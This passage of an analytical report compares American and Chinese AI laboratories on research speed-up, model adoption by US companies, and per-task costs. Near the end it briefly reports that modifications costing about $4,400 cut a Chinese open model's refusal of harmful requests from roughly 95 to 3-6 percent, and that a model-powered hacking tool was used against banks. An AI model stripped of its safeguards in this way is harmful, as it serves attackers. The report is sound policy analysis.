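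Chinese laboratories appear to be keeping up better than the same formula predicts. Under the formula, a laboratory with equal labour but a seventh of the experiment chips would find better methods at only 38 percent of the speed. But in July scaling01 calculated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year on Epoch's scale and Moonshot 13.8, against 14.3 for OpenAI. Only Anthropic was clearly faster, at 18.1 points, or 25 if the estimated score of Mythos Preview is included. The formula does not account for followers using other people's discoveries.

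A simple example shows how a compounding lead would affect the usual measures. Suppose China is six months behind, both countries gain 14 points a year, and everyone releases models immediately. The American leader then doubles its pace for a year while China continues as before.

| Time since the leader sped up | Gap | Lag | Forward lag at China's old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |
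| 3 months | 10.5 points | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 14 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 21 points | 9 months | 18 months |

If neither side sped up, all three measures would stay constant. After the leader speeds up, the ordinary lag doesn't change for six months, because China is still passing scores that the leader reached before the acceleration. The forward lag starts growing immediately and triples within the year. Someone watching only the usual "months behind" figure would miss the change at first, and would notice it even later if the leader also kept its new models private.

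### What could keep the lead from growing

Experiments may become the main limit. In Cotra's formula, ten times more labour with the same chips makes research only 3.2 times as fast, and the extra labour would help less if experiments were harder to replace with thought. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. A limit on experiments would be less comforting for China, which has far fewer chips to run them on, than for people worried about runaway acceleration.

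Forecasters who know these arguments still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

Ideas can also leak. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it thinks rivals could use what it knows. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gives competitors more information about OpenAI's position. In the example above, if copied methods and China's own AI tools let China move at 1.5 times its old pace, it would still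 be six months behind after a year, rather than nine.

Keeping a model private stops outsiders from collecting its answers and training their own models on them. A Chinese laboratory would then have to steal the weights or learn the methods from people and papers. Companies that stopped releasing their best models would lose sales but be harder to copy.

The effect of a pause depends on whether the leader delays release or training. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release, the public gap looked smaller, but OpenAI could keep using the model. A delay in training, such as the one Anthropic announced in November, slows actual progress. If the leader in the example, which moves at double speed, stopped completely for six weeks, the forward lag at the end of the year would be 15 months instead of 18.

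### The evidence from China

There is much less evidence that AI is speeding up research in Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's 33-cycle experiment is the closest comparison, but the company didn't separate the effect of automation from that of its other techniques. Liang wants DeepSeek's models to help its own researchers first, and Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the chip programs that experiments need. Chinese laboratories therefore intend to use AI in their research and have some of the tools, but this evidence doesn't establish how much faster the research now goes.

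Outside access to unreleased models is also uneven. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at four American companies in the first half of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A Chinese laboratory could be speeding up too without outsiders knowing.

If AI begins to help substantially with AI research at a particular level of capability, Chinese laboratories should reach that level some months after American ones. If that level is Mythos Preview's, scaling01's forecasts imply that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach it ten months after Anthropic's staff had access to it. They would then have a model about as useful for research, but fewer chips to run it and test the ideas it produces.

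## Who uses Chinese models, and what they cost

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository of open models in the year to November 2026. Yet revenue from all Chinese AI models is roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report, by Rhodium Group's figures. This is possible because the downloads are free, and download counts are a poor guide to how much people use a model afterwards.

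### Downloads, traffic and surveys

The download figure comes from the joint report that two House committees published on 20 November, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The figure covers only open models, so it excludes GPT and Claude. Chinese developers face little American competition among open models. The committees found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models.

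Download counts do not show how many people use a model. A student who tries a small Qwen model once counts the same as a company that serves it to millions of customers, while an automated system that downloads a new copy at every restart counts many times. Anyone who has the weights can also adapt the model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee point out, so the developer may never find out.

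OpenRouter, the marketplace where Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of the traffic, comes closer to measuring use because it counts tokens. Its rankings can change quickly. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model was in the top three, according to Gul. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, so they are more likely than other users to try something new or cheap. The traffic figures exclude people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a developer and companies that run downloaded models themselves.

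Counting tokens also favours models that write a lot. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task and MiniMax M3 used 24,000. For the same work, GLM-5.2 would produce nearly 80 percent more output.

Surveys can cover closed models and private copies, but their results depend on who is asked. In 2025 Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80 percent of start-ups using open models used Chinese ones. He explained that only 20 to 30 percent of start-ups used open models, so the share using Chinese ones was 16 to 24 percent of all start-ups, not 80 percent as people often repeated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed larger American companies the same year and found that Chinese open models made up about 1 percent of their model use. Both figures are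 now a year old, and managers may not know which model is inside a product they have bought.

### Three American companies

The House committees examined three companies in detail, including Airbnb. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, which helped prompt the investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

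DoorDash, the food-delivery company, approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which made the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use such models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". They had chosen at least Airbnb because it was known to use a Chinese model, so the cases show that large companies do serious work with these models, but not how many companies do.

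The chairmen compare Chinese AI with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American phone networks and that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly fits this comparison. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded if the developer changes the terms for later versions. However, models are harder to find than radio masts, so the committees want an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models are inside a product. This would also make it much easier to count how widely the models are used.

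### Users and revenue

OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The research firm QuestMobile counted about 145 million monthly users of DeepSeek's app in China that September, and Alibaba said in January 2026 that its Qwen app had passed 100 million monthly users. Monthly counts include people who don't use an app every week, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than the difference between these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, which leaves that market to Chinese companies.

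DeepSeek probably earns only a small part of the $10.7 billion a year that Rhodium estimates for all Chinese models, since Liang Wenfeng was hoping in May for several hundred million from business customers. Alibaba doesn't report a comparable figure for Qwen. Its AI cloud and computing services bring in nearly three times Rhodium's total, so most of that revenue must come from renting out computers and from other services.

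Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because the models are cheap. If Chinese developers charged a fifth as much per token as US developers on average and earned a tenth of the revenue, they would sell half as many tokens. That figure would exclude copies that customers run on their own servers, as Airbnb does.

### The price of a token and the cost of a task

Developers advertise a price per million tokens, but a customer pays for all the tokens a job uses:

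cost per attempt = new input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price

Cached input is text the model has already processed, and providers charge less when it is reused. An agent rereads the same files and its own earlier steps many times, so most of its input may be cached. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs a great many tokens.

Some attempts also fail. If the customer can recognise a failure and try again, then on average:

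cost per finished task = cost per attempt / success rate

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues for using frontier models even on routine requests, because a model that costs more per attempt can cost less per finished task. For example, a model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs 50 cents per finished task. A model that costs 40 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 44 cents per finished task, and somebody has to check far fewer wrong answers. OpenAI sells frontier models, but the arithmetic is right wherever success rates differ that much. On easy work, where both models nearly always succeed, the model with the lower price per attempt is cheaper.

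### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. CAISI used the developers' list prices:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
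| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Neither V4 nor GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper for every kind of work, even when both use the same number of tokens. V4 costs more than twice as much for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input. For a task with a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, V4 costs about 10 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini if 90 percent of the input is cached, and about 34 percent less if 98 percent is cached.

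CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. GPT-5.4 mini is close to V4 in ability, scoring 749 on CAISI's scale to V4's 800. The comparison therefore shows only whether V4 is cheaper than its closest cheap American rival. V4 would probably have looked much cheaper against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, but those are better models. Filtering by token price could also have excluded an American model that had expensive tokens but needed few of them.

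CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts. This probably made V4 look slightly worse, since it scored at least as well as GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks where CAISI reported results for both.

Liang told his investors in May that DeepSeek had cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been. If he meant V4 Pro, and the cut came after CAISI collected its prices, V4 would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks at the new price. On the benchmark where its cost compared worst, it would have gone from costing 41 percent more to costing about 65 percent less.

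### Did the price advantage survive the autumn?

In June, GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a month later two American models with the same score, GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, cost less. Chinese developers answered with very cheap small models. The 31 July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 at about 2.8 cents a task, a tenth of what models of similar ability cost, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 at 9 cents a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

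OpenAI then cut its prices. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it after a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol's cost at $0.72 a task, 64 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.99.

By 8 December, Chinese models had almost lost their price advantage, according to a Chinese commentary in 虎嗅 (Huxiu). It listed the US model GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 points and $1.01 a task, and the Chinese model GLM-5.4 at 42 points and $5.08 a task.

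| 2026 | Chinese model | Score | Cost per task | US model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| August (US figures from July) | GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | $0.09 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| December | GLM-5.4 | 42 | $5.08 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

The December row comes from a harder version of the index, so its scores and costs can't be compared with those above it.

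Artificial Analysis' own articles support the figures for OpenAI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points and puts its cost at about 15 percent of GPT-6 Astra's, which was $6.24 a task in October. That is about $0.94 a task, close to 虎嗅's figure. The $5.08 for GLM-5.4 is less certain because it comes from 虎嗅's report of Artificial Analysis' data.

GLM-5.4 could still plausibly cost five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, even though its list prices for input and output are lower. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), while Sol costs $2 and $10. But Z.ai charges $0.26 for cached input, while OpenAI charges $0.10 after a 95 percent discount. If all the tokens were cached input, GLM-5.4 would need only about twice as many as Sol to cost five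 times as much, but if they were all output, it would need more than eleven times as many.

Other companies can host GLM-5.4 because its weights are open. PrimeIntellect charges less than Z.ai for every type of token and only $0.10 for cached input, so the model may cost considerably less there. Liang believes no outside host can undercut DeepSeek in this way.

The best evidence that Chinese models have lost their price advantage is a broader comparison by Artificial Analysis. In November it found only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on its cost frontier, which consists of models whose scores no other model matches or beats for less money. So for any score reached on this index, the cheapest of the compared models that achieved at least that score was American.

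Price cuts alone can't explain such a complete reversal. Even at $0.72, GPT-6.1 Sol cost eight times as much per task as GLM-5.3-Flash had in August, although the two figures come from different versions of the index. The new tests probably mattered more, since the Chinese models did much worse on them. Summarizing phone calls is closer to the old tests than to research-level physics, so a business that needs such summaries may still save money with a small Chinese model. A company that insists on running a model on its own servers can't use GPT-6.2 Sol.

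All these costs are the prices customers pay, which may be less than what the developers spend. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support. OpenAI could also be selling cheaply to win customers, so a lower price doesn't prove that a model is cheaper to run.

### Is wide use worth more than the best model?

Jeffrey Ding argues from history that countries gain most from a new technology by spreading it. He reasons that a machine useful in many industries does little for productivity until ordinary companies have reorganised their work around it and trained people to use it. In Ding's account, Germany led the chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more because it had many mechanical engineers who could put machine tools to use across the economy. On this view, a six-month-old model running in every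 factory is worth more than a better one that few people use. China's AI Plus policy similarly aims to spread AI through the economy.

The argument doesn't necessarily favour China, however. Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. Chinese models also help the American companies that use them. Airbnb, for example, becomes more productive by using Alibaba's models, and Alibaba earns nothing from it.

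Beijing may expect to benefit later from the low cost of Chinese models. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "low-cost technology exports" followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a strategy works only if customers find it hard to switch, and DoorDash said it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

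The usual reply is that the most capable systems determine the most important outcomes, in research and security, and that many copies of a model don't help if none of them can do the work. In October, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 13 percent and most open-weight models scored below 10.

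Cheap models can make up part of such a difference by trying repeatedly, provided somebody can recognise the right answer. If V4.1-Flash had an independent 13 percent chance at every task on each attempt, seven attempts would give it a 62 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as Astra's score. But its 13 percent score more likely means that it can do a few of the tasks fairly reliably and most of them never, in which case repeated attempts would add little.

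A widely available model can do damage in security without being the best. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. They also report that Z.ai's newest open model refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests at first, but only 3 to 6 percent after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. A better private model could help defenders find the same weaknesses first, but this also depends on diffusion, because banks and power companies must have access to the model and repair what it finds.

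### A crowd of laboratories

Gul thinks different Chinese companies may each surpass the Americans at something, as ByteDance has tried to do in video, so it may be a mistake to look for a single one that overtakes OpenAI or Anthropic. He also thinks that having so many Chinese companies makes surprises more likely. His most surprising example is Meituan, which he says trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

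The 2026 record partly supports him. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax each had the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index at some point that year, so China would have lost little if any one of them had failed. But five companies in places 12 to 17 are no substitute for one in first place, because nobody can combine their models into a better one.

Competition among the many Chinese developers probably helps adoption. It keeps prices low and gives customers many models to choose from, which is how DoorDash came to run 25 Chinese model families. It also makes it hard for any of the developers to raise prices later, and they need the money to buy chips.
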